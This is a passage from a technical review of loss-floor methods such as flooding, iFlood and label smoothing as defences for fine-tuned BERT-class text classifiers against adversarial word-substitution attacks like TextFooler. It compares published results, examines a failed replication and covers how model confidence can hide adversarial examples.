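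In their theorem, an uphill step followed by a downhill step is equivalent to a forward estimate of the penalty's gradient, which uses a point slightly uphill on the loss surface. The reverse order is equivalent to a backward estimate. In experiments that used the penalty explicitly, the forward estimate gave better test accuracy. But training a flooded network with strictly alternating steps produces both kinds of pair, so it's unclear which should dominate.

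The forward version is closely related to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM takes a trial step uphill, computes the gradient there, then uses that gradient to step downhill from the original point. SAM needs two gradient computations per update, while flooding needs one.

Small gradients may not explain why flooding helps, because Karakida and colleagues found that ordinary training without a floor also ends with a gradient close to zero. This happens whatever the learning rate, because the loss is close to zero. A flooded network has a smaller gradient than other networks at the same positive loss, but not than a network trained without a floor. If flatness explains the benefit, the relevant kind must be something like low curvature. Ishida and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they moved a trained network's parameters along a line and plotted the test loss, the curve was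 lower and flatter after a long period of flooding than when the network first reached the flood level.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that both steps use the same loss, which is true if every update uses the whole training set. In practice, consecutive steps use different batches. If the first batch has gradient g₁ and the second has gradient g₂, the net movement includes ε(g₂ − g₁), which is proportional to ε rather than ε². When the learning rate is small, this term will usually be much larger than the one in the formula.

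Flooding steps downhill on batches whose loss is above b and uphill on batches whose loss is below it, so its steps are not just random noise. Near the flood level, it tends to unlearn the easier batches and learn the harder ones, which brings their losses closer together. This effect is unrelated to flatness and could matter more.

The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent with small steps. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.00005. With plain gradient descent at the lower rate, 5,000 alternating updates would shrink the gradient along a direction of curvature 100 by only 1%. Adam's rescaling may make the steps much larger, but then the formula no longer applies directly. The flattening may therefore be weak in a run of a few epochs.

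### Flat in the weights, steep in the inputs

Even a strong flattening effect would apply to changes in the network's parameters, whereas an attacker changes the input. To connect the two, Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that associates robustness with a loss surface that is smooth in the parameters. They also added random noise to the word embeddings of SST-2 sentences and found that the loss changed less in their flooded model than in ordinary BERT or in several adversarially trained models.

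This is relevant evidence, but random noise is a milder test than an attack that searches for the worst change. A less confident model's loss may also change less under noise simply because its scores are smaller.

A linear classifier shows why the loss can have one kind of flatness without the other. If the margin is w · x, the gradient of the loss has length (1 − p)‖x‖ with respect to the weights and (1 − p)‖w‖ with respect to the input. For a given confidence p, the first depends on the size of the input and the second on the size of the weights. The loss can therefore be flat with respect to the weights even if the classifier has large weights on features that an attacker can change. Both gradients also contain the factor 1 − p, so either can be small just because the model is very confident.

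Flatness in the parameters depends partly on how the weights are scaled. In many networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes the gradient but leaves every prediction the same. A network that has moved to a flatter region may be more robust, but the derivation alone therefore doesn't guarantee it.

### A floor for the batch or for each example

The original form of flooding compares only the average loss of a batch with the flood level. If the flood level is 0.2 and a batch has four examples with losses of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.5, the average is 0.1325, so flooding performs gradient ascent on all four. This raises the loss of the hard example, even though that loss is already well above 0.2.

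The uphill step affects the hard example most. If the examples' features are of similar size, the hard example contributes about 93% of the summed gradient magnitudes, so the network mostly unlearns that example, and the losses on the easy ones barely change. If the easy losses stay at 0.01, the batch average reaches 0.2 only when the hard example's loss reaches 0.77, at which point the network misclassifies it.

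The average loss of a batch can stay at or above the floor while nearly all the easy examples stay close to zero loss. This weakens the idea that flooding makes a network keep learning from its easy examples.

Xie and colleagues proposed iFlood, short for individual flooding, which applies the floor before averaging:

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(|L_i - b| + b\big)$$

In the batch of four, iFlood does gradient ascent on the three easy examples and gradient descent on the hard one, pushing every loss towards 0.2. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a flood level of 0.03, individual losses clustered near 0.03 under iFlood, while a considerable share were far from it under ordinary flooding. As the flood level rose, training accuracy fell quickly under ordinary flooding but hardly changed under iFlood until the level exceeded 0.6.

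The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test data, averaged over five runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SST-2 | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.6 | 78.2 | 91.9 | 90.4 |
| Flooding | 94.6 | 78.6 | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| iFlood | 95.0 | 79.1 | 92.1 | 91.2 |

iFlood was best throughout, but the differences are small. The SST-2 test set they used has 872 sentences, so a gain of 0.2 points is about two sentences. They make a better case for its stability. On SST-2, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.21 points with iFlood and 0.37 with flooding, and the predictions of separately trained models were also more alike.

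iFlood resembles the margin-control loss of Puli and colleagues, since both are lowest when every example has the same positive loss. They treat examples beyond that point differently. With b = 0.2, an example with a margin of 7 pulls on the parameters with a strength of only 0.001 under iFlood, because its original gradient is tiny and iFlood merely reverses it. The margin-control loss pushes back with a strength of 0.98. Neither flooding nor iFlood can do much for an example that has already reached a near-zero loss. To keep examples at the floor, they have to be in place before the network becomes very confident.

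Holland and Nakatani (2023), in *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding*, proposed a gentler per-example floor. Flooding and iFlood switch abruptly between full downhill and full uphill steps. Soft ascent-descent instead multiplies each example's gradient by a weight that passes smoothly through zero:

$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{L_i - b}{\sqrt{(L_i - b)^2 + 1}}$$

With b = 0.2, the weight is −0.19 for a loss of 0.01, zero for a loss of 0.2, and 0.29 for a loss of 0.5. The weight never exceeds 1, even for a mislabelled example with a huge loss.

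On four image datasets, soft ascent-descent was about as accurate as flooding, and SAM was slightly more accurate than both. The main advantage of soft ascent-descent was in the test loss. On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test loss was 3.27 with ordinary training, 1.24 with flooding and 1.17 with soft ascent-descent. All of these methods therefore make the network less confident in its wrong answers without greatly reducing how many it gives.

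### Higher floors for harder examples, or for easier ones

A single floor treats all examples alike, although some deserve more confidence than others. Bae and colleagues' method, AdaFlood, gives each example its own floor, based on how difficult it is for a model that hasn't trained on it. They divide the training set into parts, train auxiliary models with one part left out at a time, and record the probability that the model gives to the correct label of each left-out example. The floor for example *i* is then

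$$b_i = -\ln\big[(1-\gamma)\,p_i + \gamma\big]$$

where pᵢ is that probability and γ, between 0 and 1, controls how far to trust the label over the auxiliary model. With γ = 0.2, an easy phrase with a probability of 0.99 gets a floor of 0.008. An odd phrase with a probability of 0.30 gets a floor of 0.82, which is high enough that the main model will settle on the wrong answer for it. That makes sense if the label is a mistake, but not if the phrase is merely unusual.

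Training auxiliary models takes extra compute. Bae and colleagues describe a faster option, which is to train one model on all the data, reset its last few layers, and retrain those layers with each part of the data left out in turn. The resulting floors had a rank correlation of 0.63 with those from 50 separately trained models.

On CIFAR-100, AdaFlood reached a clean accuracy of 62.3%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary training and 61.6% for iFlood. On CIFAR-10, it reached 90.8%, compared with 90.4% and 90.6%. Its advantage in clean accuracy over the other loss floors grew when many labels were wrong.

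The reasoning behind AdaFlood is almost the opposite of Zheng and colleagues'. Bae and colleagues think a network can safely fit easy examples to near-zero loss, and that the harm comes from forcing down the loss on noisy or unusual ones. Zheng and colleagues want to hold up the loss on robust examples, which are nearly all easy. The two views don't strictly contradict each other, because one concerns clean accuracy and the other robustness. But for an easy example such as "a good time", Bae and colleagues would set a low floor and Zheng and colleagues a high one.

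A more recent method uses higher floors for examples that the network learns quickly. Aizawa, Naito and Fukuda (2025), in *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification*, studied datasets in which some classes are much more common than others. Networks fit the common classes faster than the rare ones, so the method sets each class's floor in proportion to that class's share of the training set.

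On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was ten times the size of its smallest, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 71.5%. When the largest class was a hundred times as big, it rose from 52.9% to 53.2%. Each figure averages three runs, and the gains are no bigger than the standard deviation between runs of ordinary training. The floors were also very low. The highest base level tested was 0.1, which gives even the most common class a floor of about 0.04, allowing a confidence of 96%. These results weakly support the idea that fitting easy examples too well does harm.

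### Choosing the flood level

If b is too low, the floor makes no difference, and if it is too high, the network doesn't learn the task. Ishida and colleagues tried many values and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. This is harder when the goal is robustness, because testing each value then requires running an attack. Liu and colleagues found that even slight changes to b could greatly change BERT's accuracy under attack.

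They propose to narrow the search with a quantity called gradient accordance. Their idea is to set b to the training loss at the point where the model is about to overfit, and to find that point by checking whether learning from some examples still helps with others. If a small downhill step on one example has gradient g₁, it changes the loss on another example by about

$$\Delta L_2 \approx -\varepsilon\, g_1 \cdot g_2$$

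When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the step lowers both losses. When they point in opposing directions, the step lowers one loss and raises the other.

Comparing every pair of examples would be far too slow, so Liu and colleagues split each batch by class and compute one gradient per class. They then take the cosine similarity between the gradient for a class in one batch and the gradient for a different class in another batch, and average it over all such pairs of classes and all pairs of batches in an epoch or part of an epoch. The average is positive early in training. When it turns negative, an update that lowers the loss on one batch tends to raise it on the others. Liu and colleagues search for b among values near the training loss at that point.

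On SST-2, the best flood level lay within this range. But the method only works if accordance clearly changes sign, and on QNLI, a dataset about whether a sentence answers a question, it changed so little that the right moment was hard to identify. Accordance could also turn negative without the model having overfitted the easy examples, because late in training most of the gradient comes from a few unfitted examples, which may be mislabelled or unusual.

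Xie and colleagues offer a different rule for setting the flood level when some labels are wrong. If a share α of the labels is wrong, a well-calibrated model should give each training label a probability of about 1 − α, which corresponds to a flood level of −ln(1 − α). With 10% wrong labels, the flood level is 0.105. This fits Ishida and colleagues' finding that noisier data needs a higher flood level. The rule gives no guidance on robustness, because it sets the flood level to zero for any perfectly labelled dataset.

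### Label smoothing as a floor

Label smoothing is an older technique that also keeps the loss above zero. Instead of training the network to give the correct label a probability of 1, it spreads a share s of the probability evenly over all K classes, so the target for the correct label becomes

$$t = 1 - s + \frac{s}{K}$$

With two classes and a smoothing of 0.8, the target is 0.6 for the correct label and 0.4 for the other. The smoothed loss is lowest when the network gives exactly these probabilities, and its value is then

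$$-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 = 0.673$$

Training cannot reduce the loss below this number, but the number is not comparable with a flood level because it includes the penalty for the wrong class. The ordinary loss at a probability of 0.6 is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.511, which is the flood level that corresponds to this much smoothing. A flood level of 0.2 corresponds to a smoothing of about 0.36.

Xie and colleagues proved that label smoothing and iFlood can always be matched in this way. With more than two classes, minimising the label smoothing loss also requires the network to divide the remaining probability equally among the wrong classes, while iFlood allows any division. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so a network that minimises one loss also minimises the other.

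Label smoothing and iFlood still approach that minimum differently. Under label smoothing, an example's gradient is proportional to the gap between its current probability and the target, so it shrinks as the example gets close, and training can settle. Under iFlood with a flood level of 0.511, the gradient of an example near that level has a strength of about 0.4 on either side and reverses abruptly at the level, so training keeps jumping back and forth. Label smoothing therefore provides the floor without the alternating steps that are supposed to lead to flatter regions.

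### Three explanations and what they predict

Loss floors might improve robustness in at least three ways.

The first is continued learning, the explanation Zheng and colleagues give. Holding an easy example at a positive loss keeps its gradient from vanishing. But around the floor, the updates that raise and lower its loss largely cancel, so a larger gradient doesn't by itself mean the network is learning anything new. In the example with two features, a floor helped only when it applied to each phrase separately and the data included exceptions to the fragile pattern.

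Another possibility is that the alternating steps lead to flatter minima. If so, it should matter little which examples have the floor, SAM should work about as well as flooding, and label smoothing should help much less.

Finally, a loss floor makes the network less confident. Halving all of its scores, for instance, would lower its confidence without changing any of its answers, so the same altered sentences would still fool it. An attack guided by confidence, such as TextFooler, might just have more trouble finding them.

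The explanations could all be partly right, but they predict different results in some fairly simple experiments:

| Experiment | Continued learning | Flatter minima | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor on fragile examples instead of robust ones | Much smaller gain | Similar gain | Similar gain if confidence falls as much |
| Label smoothing with a matching target | Similar gain | Little gain | Similar gain |
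| SAM without a floor | Little gain | Similar gain | Little gain unless confidence also falls |
| Attack that uses only the predicted labels | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain disappears |

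## Whether a loss floor makes standard fine-tuning more robust

The most direct way to test a loss floor as a defence is to fine-tune a model with flooding, change nothing else, and then attack it. Liu and colleagues did this with BERT-base on five datasets and got large gains in robustness. Zheng and colleagues got larger gains by flooding only the robust examples, but another team got no gain from flooding alone on SST-2.

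### Flooding every batch

Besides SST-2, QNLI and the IMDB film reviews, Liu and colleagues used MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, and AG News, where it sorts news stories into four topics. They trained for ten epochs and attacked the final model. In addition to TextFooler, they used BERT-Attack, which gets its replacement words from BERT, and TextBugger, which can also misspell words.

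They compared flooding with four established defences. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT are forms of adversarial training that perturb the word embeddings. InfoBERT adds terms to the loss that discourage the model from keeping noisy information. The table gives percentage accuracy under the TextFooler attack. Flooding-X is ordinary flooding with b chosen from the range found using gradient accordance.

| Dataset (training examples) | Standard fine-tuning | Best established defence | Flooding | Flooding-X |
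|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (3,700) | 6.4 | 9.1 (InfoBERT) | 15.9 | 19.9 |
| IMDB (25,000) | 24.5 | 29.5 (FreeLB) | 39.5 | 40.5 |
| SST-2 (67,000) | 10.8 | 19.6 (TAVAT) | 26.4 | 34.9 |
| QNLI (105,000) | 5.3 | 28.1 (PGD) | 24.8 | 27.9 |
| AG News (120,000) | 20.5 | 39.7 (TAVAT) | 38.8 | 42.4 |

Flooding-X beat standard fine-tuning by 13 to 24 points, and its clean accuracy was at least as high on every dataset. It did best in 12 of the 15 comparisons across the three attacks and five datasets. PGD did best in the remaining three, by 0.2 points on QNLI under TextFooler and by about four or five points in the other two.

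Liu and colleagues say that flooding works better on smaller datasets because a network memorises them more easily. Its lead over the established defences does fit this pattern, at more than ten points on the three smaller datasets and under three on the two larger ones. But its gain over standard fine-tuning is smallest on MRPC, the smallest dataset. That gain should have been large if memorisation were the main problem that flooding solves.

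Flooding adds little training time. An epoch on SST-2 took 260 seconds with standard fine-tuning, 272 with flooding and 1,305 with PGD. On QNLI and IMDB, flooding added less than 3% to the training time, while the established defences took three to eighteen times as long as standard fine-tuning. But these times exclude the search for b, which needs a separate training run and attack for each candidate level. Trying twenty levels on SST-2 would take about four times as long as a single PGD run of the same number of epochs.

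The search is hard to avoid because the results depend so much on b. Flooding and Flooding-X use the same loss, so they should differ only in the value of b. For plain flooding, Liu and colleagues tried levels in steps of 0.01 and reported the best result, which should be about as good as anything found in a narrower range. Flooding-X still scored 8.5 points higher on SST-2. The best level may fall between two steps, in which case a shift of less than 0.01 changes the score by several points, or two training runs at nearly the same level may differ by that much through luck. Either would make the defence hard to rely on.

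They also tracked accuracy under attack during training on SST-2. By the fifth epoch, the Flooding-X model was about as robust as the standard model was after ten. Its robustness rose steeply from the seventh epoch. They attribute this to more frequent steps that increase the loss, since by then the loss on most batches was dropping below b.

This timing fits all three explanations of why a floor might help. Flooding has no effect until the loss reaches b, so continued learning, flatter minima and lower confidence would all produce gains from then on. The gains in the table don't distinguish between the explanations either, because the floor applied to the whole training set.

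### A floor on the robust examples only

The method that Zheng and colleagues propose has two stages. In the first, they rank the training examples by their loss under perturbation over ten epochs. In the second, they fine-tune a new model on all the data for five epochs, but with a different loss for the most robust examples:

$$\ell'_i = \begin{cases} |\ell_i - b| + b & \text{if example } i \text{ is among the most robust} \\ \ell_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

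They set b to 0.2 and apply the floor to the most robust 30% of SST-2 and the most robust half of QQP and AG News. The formula applies the floor to each example separately, as in iFlood, so high losses on a few hard examples can't keep the batch average above the floor while the losses on easy examples fall below it. In a second version of the method, they replace flooding with label smoothing of 0.8 on the same examples.

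The targeted method loses most of flooding's computational advantage. The final training run involves no attack, but choosing robust examples for it takes eight perturbation steps in each of ten epochs, or about 80 extra gradient computations per training example. Five epochs of adversarial training with eight steps per epoch would need about 40.

The table gives percentage accuracy under TextFooler. RobustT, one of the defences they compared, extracts a more robust sub-network from BERT.

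| Dataset | Standard fine-tuning | Best established defence | Flooding on robust examples | Smoothing on robust examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6.1 | 29.4 (FreeLB) | 46.8 | 47.3 |
| QQP | 20.8 | 37.3 (RobustT) | 39.4 | 44.5 |
| AG News | 14.7 | 36.0 (PGD) | 76.6 | 79.4 |

Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of standard fine-tuning on all three datasets. Accuracy also improved under the other attacks. On SST-2, flooding the robust examples raised accuracy from 3.8% to 42.4% under BERT-Attack and from 28.7% to 55.9% under TextBugger.

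The floor also avoids the main drawback of training on the robust half alone, which is lower clean accuracy. On QQP, training on that half alone gave 28.7% accuracy under attack and reduced clean accuracy to 75.5%. Training on all the data with a floor on the robust half gave 39.4% accuracy under attack and 90.9% clean accuracy. On SST-2, the same change raised accuracy under attack from 23.9% to 46.0%. So the other half of the data does little harm to robustness once the floor is in place, and the model needs it for the task.

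The AG News result is high enough to call for caution. Adversarial training, which shows the model perturbed examples throughout training, reached 36.0%, while a small change to the loss on half of the unaltered examples reached 76.6%. Liu and colleagues reached only 42.4% on the same dataset when they applied flooding to every example. An attack guided by the model's confidence may also have more trouble with a model trained to be less confident.

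### Moving the floor to other examples

Zheng and colleagues then ran the most important control for their account. They put the loss floor on the swing examples or the non-robust ones instead, and trained on the rest of the data as usual. If the gain depends on something particular to the robust examples, it should mostly disappear. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler with the floor on half of the training set.

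| Half with the floor | SST-2, flooding | SST-2, smoothing | QQP, flooding | QQP, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Robust | 46.0 | 41.4 | 39.4 | 44.5 |
| Swing | 14.6 | 26.3 | 29.0 | 35.2 |
| Non-robust | 11.9 | 7.1 | 27.6 | 24.2 |

On SST-2, flooding the robust half added 40 points, while flooding the non-robust half added six. This is the best evidence that flooding works through continued learning. If it worked by moving the network to flatter minima, gradient ascent steps on either half should have helped about equally.

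Flooding may have been less active on the non-robust half, though. A floor of 0.2 only affects examples whose loss is below 0.2, and the loss on non-robust examples falls more slowly. Fewer examples below the floor would mean fewer uphill steps, and so a smaller gain under any of the explanations.

The smoothing results mostly answer this objection. Label smoothing lowers an example's target probability from the start, here to 0.6, whatever its loss. Yet smoothing the non-robust half of SST-2 gave 7.1%, hardly better than no smoothing, while smoothing the robust half gave 41.4%.

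That is also some evidence against the idea that a floor works only by lowering confidence. Training the model towards a probability of 0.6 on half the data must make it less sure of many phrases, yet this brought almost no gain when that half was the non-robust one. But the attack uses the model's confidence on test sentences, which Zheng and colleagues don't report. If smoothing the robust half lowered that confidence much more than smoothing the non-robust half did, lower confidence could still explain the difference.

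Label imbalance might also play a part, since the robust phrases they print are nearly all positive, but it seems unlikely to explain the main result. Suppose the floor holds mostly positive phrases at a score gap of 1.5, while the gap for negative phrases grows to 7. A sentence with evidence halfway between the two would then get a gap of 2.75 in favour of "negative". Swapping words usually weakens the evidence, so the model would tend to fall back on "negative", and negative sentences would survive the attack. They make up about half the test set, which is close to the 46.0% result. But the same reasoning predicts that flooding the mostly negative half should protect the positive sentences, and that gave only 11.9%. AG News has four topics, so falling back on one of them would protect only about a quarter of the stories. Measuring accuracy under attack separately for each label would be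 an easy check.

On QQP, however, flooding the non-robust half raised accuracy under attack from 20.8% to 27.6%, which conflicts with Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that regularising non-robust examples doesn't improve robustness. With 1,000 test examples, a difference above four points would rarely arise from the choice of test examples alone. The 6.8-point gain is more than a third of the 18.6 points from flooding the robust half. Flooding the swing half gained 8.2 points, some of which may come from the robust examples it contains. Part of the benefit on QQP therefore doesn't seem to depend on which examples have the floor, as we would expect if flooding helps through flatter minima or lower confidence.

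They also varied the share of training examples given a loss floor, starting with the most robust. Robustness improved up to a certain share and then got worse. This somewhat favours continued learning as the explanation, because the examples added last are the least robust. An effect of confidence alone should keep growing as the floor covers more of the data. But too much regularisation of any kind can damage a model, so the decline isn't strong evidence.

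### When the floor covers only a few examples

A loss floor should help most per example on the most robust tenth of the data. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler when the floor covers different shares of the training set, always chosen from the most robust examples.

| Share with the floor | SST-2, flooding | SST-2, smoothing | QQP, flooding | QQP, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.4 | 32.0 | 20.8 | 37.4 |
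| 30% | 46.8 | 47.3 | 31.6 | 41.0 |
| 50% | 46.0 | 41.4 | 39.4 | 44.5 |

Flooding a tenth of the phrases in SST-2 quadrupled accuracy under attack, but flooding a tenth of QQP left it at 20.8%, the same as standard fine-tuning. Smoothing the same tenth of QQP raised it to 37.4%, so restricting these examples can make a difference. Without the smoothing result, the QQP flooding figure would count against continued learning, since these examples are supposed to be the richest source of robust features.

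The likely reason is that smoothing pushes back harder than flooding when the model becomes too confident. When 90% of the data trains without a floor, those examples make the model more confident about everything, including the floored tenth. Suppose this raises the probability of a floored example's label to 0.999. Flooding then pushes back with a strength of only 0.001, too little to lower that probability, while smoothing pushes back with a strength of about 0.4. This would also explain why smoothing's advantage shrinks as the floor covers more of the data, from 16.6 points to 5.1 on QQP and from 6.6 to −4.6 on SST-2.

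Smoothing's success is a problem for the flat-minima explanation, because smoothing has no alternating steps. It still did about as well as flooding in the main results on SST-2, and better on QQP and AG News. Flatness might also help, but these gains don't require it.

Continued learning and lower confidence are harder to separate as explanations, because flooding and smoothing lower confidence by different amounts. A flood level of 0.2 allows a probability of 0.82 on the correct label, while smoothing of 0.8 aims for 0.6 with two classes. With the four topics of AG News, the smoothing target is 0.4 for the correct topic and 0.2 for each of the others. Smoothing, which lowers confidence more, did better on QQP and AG News, as the lower-confidence explanation predicts. Results on the swing examples of SST-2 also fit that explanation. With 30% of the data, smoothing these examples gave 32.7%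 and flooding them gave 7.9%, although the account singles out the robust examples, not the swing examples.

Zheng and colleagues report no control with a floor on a random half of the data, which would measure how much a floor helps regardless of which examples it covers. They also report none with a floor on the half with low, stable ordinary loss, which would be useful because the broader claim is about easy examples and many of those are fragile. The controls they do report cover only SST-2 and QQP, so it is unclear whether the choice of examples mattered on AG News, where the gain was largest.

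### A failed replication

Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, tried flooding alone on SST-2, using BERT-base and TextFooler. They say they took their flood levels from the work on Flooding-X.

| Flood level b | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no flooding) | 92.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.0125 | 91.8 | 4.9 |
| 0.025 | 91.8 | 7.5 |
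| 0.05 | 92.0 | 4.1 |

None of the levels made a useful difference. The figures show no trend, and with 872 test sentences, each has a margin of error of one to two points. Zhu and Rao conclude that flooding alone can't make a model robust, and they note that this contradicts Liu and colleagues.

The failure carries more weight because five researchers, including both lead authors, worked on both Flooding-X and the targeted method, so the positive results don't come from independent teams. On the other hand, Zhu and Rao trained only one model per flood level, and their experiment differs from the other two in several ways. The table compares the three set-ups on SST-2, with percentage accuracy under TextFooler.

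| | Liu and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Zhu and Rao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 10.8 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| FreeLB | 15.4 | 29.4 | 8.9 |
| InfoBERT | 18.6 | 18.3 | 6.3 |
| TAVAT | 19.6 | Not tested | 14.6 |
| Flooding | 26.4 to 34.9 | 46.8 | 4.1 to 7.5 |
| Flood level | Not listed | 0.2 | 0.0125 to 0.05 |
| Floor acts on | Batch average | Each robust example | Batch average |
| Epochs | 10 | 5 | Not stated |
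| Test sentences | About 1,800 | 1,000 | 872 |

The flood level is the most obvious difference from the targeted method. A level of 0.05 lets the model give the correct label a probability of 0.95, so it restrains the model much less than a level of 0.2. Because the floor acts on the batch average, it may not restrain the easy examples at all. In a batch of 32, one phrase with a loss of 1.6 keeps the average at 0.05 even if the other 31 have zero loss. At a level of 0.2, it would take four such phrases. Zhu and Rao may therefore have tested a floor that left nearly all the easy examples close to zero loss, in which case their result would be little evidence for or against the account of early memorisation.

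This can't explain the disagreement with Liu and colleagues, who also flooded the batch average. If Zhu and Rao copied Liu and colleagues' levels, the two teams used nearly the same floor and got opposite results. The extreme sensitivity to b could reconcile the results, since three levels might all miss a narrow peak. But then the gain would depend on a setting that other researchers can easily miss even when they try to follow the original work.

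The length of training could matter too. With Flooding-X, robustness rose most steeply after the seventh epoch, so a shorter run would miss much of the gain. Zhu and Rao don't say how many epochs they used for this experiment. Still, Zheng and colleagues needed only five epochs, with a higher loss floor applied to individual examples.

The studies also used different software. Liu and colleagues built their models in MindSpore, a deep-learning framework, while the other two teams used the Hugging Face library of pretrained models. All three ran TextFooler through the same package, TextAttack, which makes a faulty attack in one of the studies less likely, though they may have used different versions or settings.

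The teams' results also differ for defences other than flooding. Zhu and Rao found no benefit from InfoBERT and a gain of only 1.9 points from FreeLB. FreeLB added 4.6 points in the Flooding-X experiments and 23.3 in those of Zheng and colleagues, although all three teams name the same model, dataset and attack. Zhu and Rao ran the defences with ten perturbation steps and Liu and colleagues with five, which may account for some of the difference. But TAVAT doubled accuracy under attack for Zhu and Rao, and its gain of 7.6 points is close to the 8.8 in the Flooding-X experiments. Zhu and Rao's set-up can therefore show a gain when a defence works, so an insensitive test is not a good explanation for the failure of flooding.

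Luck in the search for b may have inflated the Flooding-X results. Testing twenty flood levels and reporting the best would, on average, pick a result about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean even if b made no difference. For this to produce the whole 15.6-point gain from plain flooding on SST-2, accuracy under attack would have to vary between runs with a standard deviation of more than eight points. That is a large spread, and luck on that scale is unlikely on all five datasets. But luck could easily account for a few points, and none of the three papers reports the variation between runs.

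So the contradiction remains unexplained. A useful replication would run flooding at levels from 0.01 to 0.3, on the average loss of each batch and on the loss of each example, for ten epochs and with several random starts. Almost any research group could do this on one dataset the size of SST-2, since a flooded epoch takes under five minutes on a single older graphics card.

### Small models from 2022 and 2023

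All of these results date from 2022 and 2023 and come from BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter encoder that labels text rather than generating it. A newer paper on defences, *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), repeats the explanation that flooding leads a model into a smooth region of its parameters. The largest model in that study has 435 million parameters, and the only generative one, a version of OPT, has 125 million. All of these models are much smaller than the language models in wide use in 2026.

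A test from 2025 or 2026 on a large generative model would be more informative, but none has turned up so far. The BERT results are a poor guide to how a loss floor would affect such a model. A larger model may start fine-tuning with more robust features, so a floor would improve robustness less. It may also fit easy examples within a few dozen updates, so a floor would have to take effect almost from the start.

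## Whether the measured gain is real robustness

TextFooler and the other attacks in these tests use the model's confidence to choose each step. A model can therefore score well under attack because few altered sentences cause errors, or because the attack fails to find the ones that do. Raina and colleagues showed that failed searches alone can triple a model's accuracy under attack, and they call the result an illusion of robustness.

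### The same answers with different confidence

Raina and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They then changed each model's confidence without retraining it, by dividing its class scores by a constant, the temperature T, before turning them into probabilities:

$$p(c) = \frac{e^{\,l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{\,l_i/T}}$$

Here $l_c$ is the score of class c. A score gap of 1.5 between two classes gives a confidence of 82% at T = 1, 54% at T = 10 and 99.99997% at T = 0.1. Temperature doesn't change which class scores highest, so the same altered sentences fool the model at every temperature.

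On the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, which other papers call MR, DeBERTa's average confidence was 97.1%. Two extreme temperatures changed it to 99.98% and 50.00007%. The researchers ran four attacks at the TextAttack library's default settings: PWWS, TextFooler and BAE, which swap words, and DeepWordBug, which changes characters. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack, averaged over three training runs. Clean accuracy was 89.0% throughout.

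| DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 | 31.4 |
| Extremely overconfident | 54.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 | 37.7 |
| Extremely underconfident | 21.0 | 25.2 | 32.2 | 31.2 |

Overconfidence had a similar effect on BERT, raising its accuracy under TextFooler from 21.0% to 45.8%, while underconfidence left it at 21.0%. On AG News, though, DeBERTa looked much more robust both when overconfident (84.8%) and when underconfident (59.2%) than with ordinary confidence (31.6%). On a set of tweets labelled with six emotions, it scored 16.6% when overconfident, 6.8% when underconfident and 5.8% with ordinary confidence.

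Raina and colleagues explain that an extremely confident model gives the attack almost no signal, because its probabilities barely move when a word changes. They ranked the words of each review by TextFooler's importance score, and the rankings for the ordinary and overconfident versions of DeBERTa were quite different, with an average rank correlation of 0.29.

With two classes, rounding must cause most of this. At any temperature, the probability of the correct label rises and falls with the score gap. TextFooler only compares probabilities to find which deletion or replacement lowers them most, so in exact arithmetic changing the temperature would not affect its choices. But computers usually store these probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which round to exactly 1 once the gap passes about 17. Every word then has an importance of zero. The attack can still find a single swap that flips the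 answer, but if a sentence needs three swaps, the probabilities don't show which first swap brings it closer. At the other extreme, where the probabilities are close to 50%, there are only about a dozen 32-bit numbers between 50% and 50.00007%.

With more than two classes, temperature matters even without rounding. Suppose a model gives a news story scores of 4 for sport, 2 for business, and 0 for world news and science. One replacement word would raise business by 1, and another would raise both world news and science by 1. The first word brings the story closer to being misclassified. The attack picks that word at T = 1, because it lowers the probability of sport to 71%, compared with 81% for the second. Above a temperature of about 2.9, the attack picks the second word, because the average score of the wrong classes then matters more than the highest one. This may partly explain why underconfidence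 hid so many adversarial examples on AG News. It can't be the whole explanation, since the effect was tiny on the tweets classified into six emotions, although the ordinary attack already succeeded on nearly all of those.

### Calibrating the attack

An attacker can undo the effect by choosing their own temperature. In the simpler method, the attacker picks the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a labelled validation set, runs the attack on the rescaled model, then tries the altered sentences on the original model. With this calibration, the overconfident DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler fell from 54.4% to 17.8%, the same as the ordinary model's.

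Calibration did not work for the underconfident model, whose accuracy went from 21.0% to 21.9%. The numerical search for a temperature had failed, and average confidence was still about 50%. Trying different temperatures and keeping the one at which DeepWordBug lowers validation accuracy the most was slower, but it brought accuracy down to 17.8% here too.

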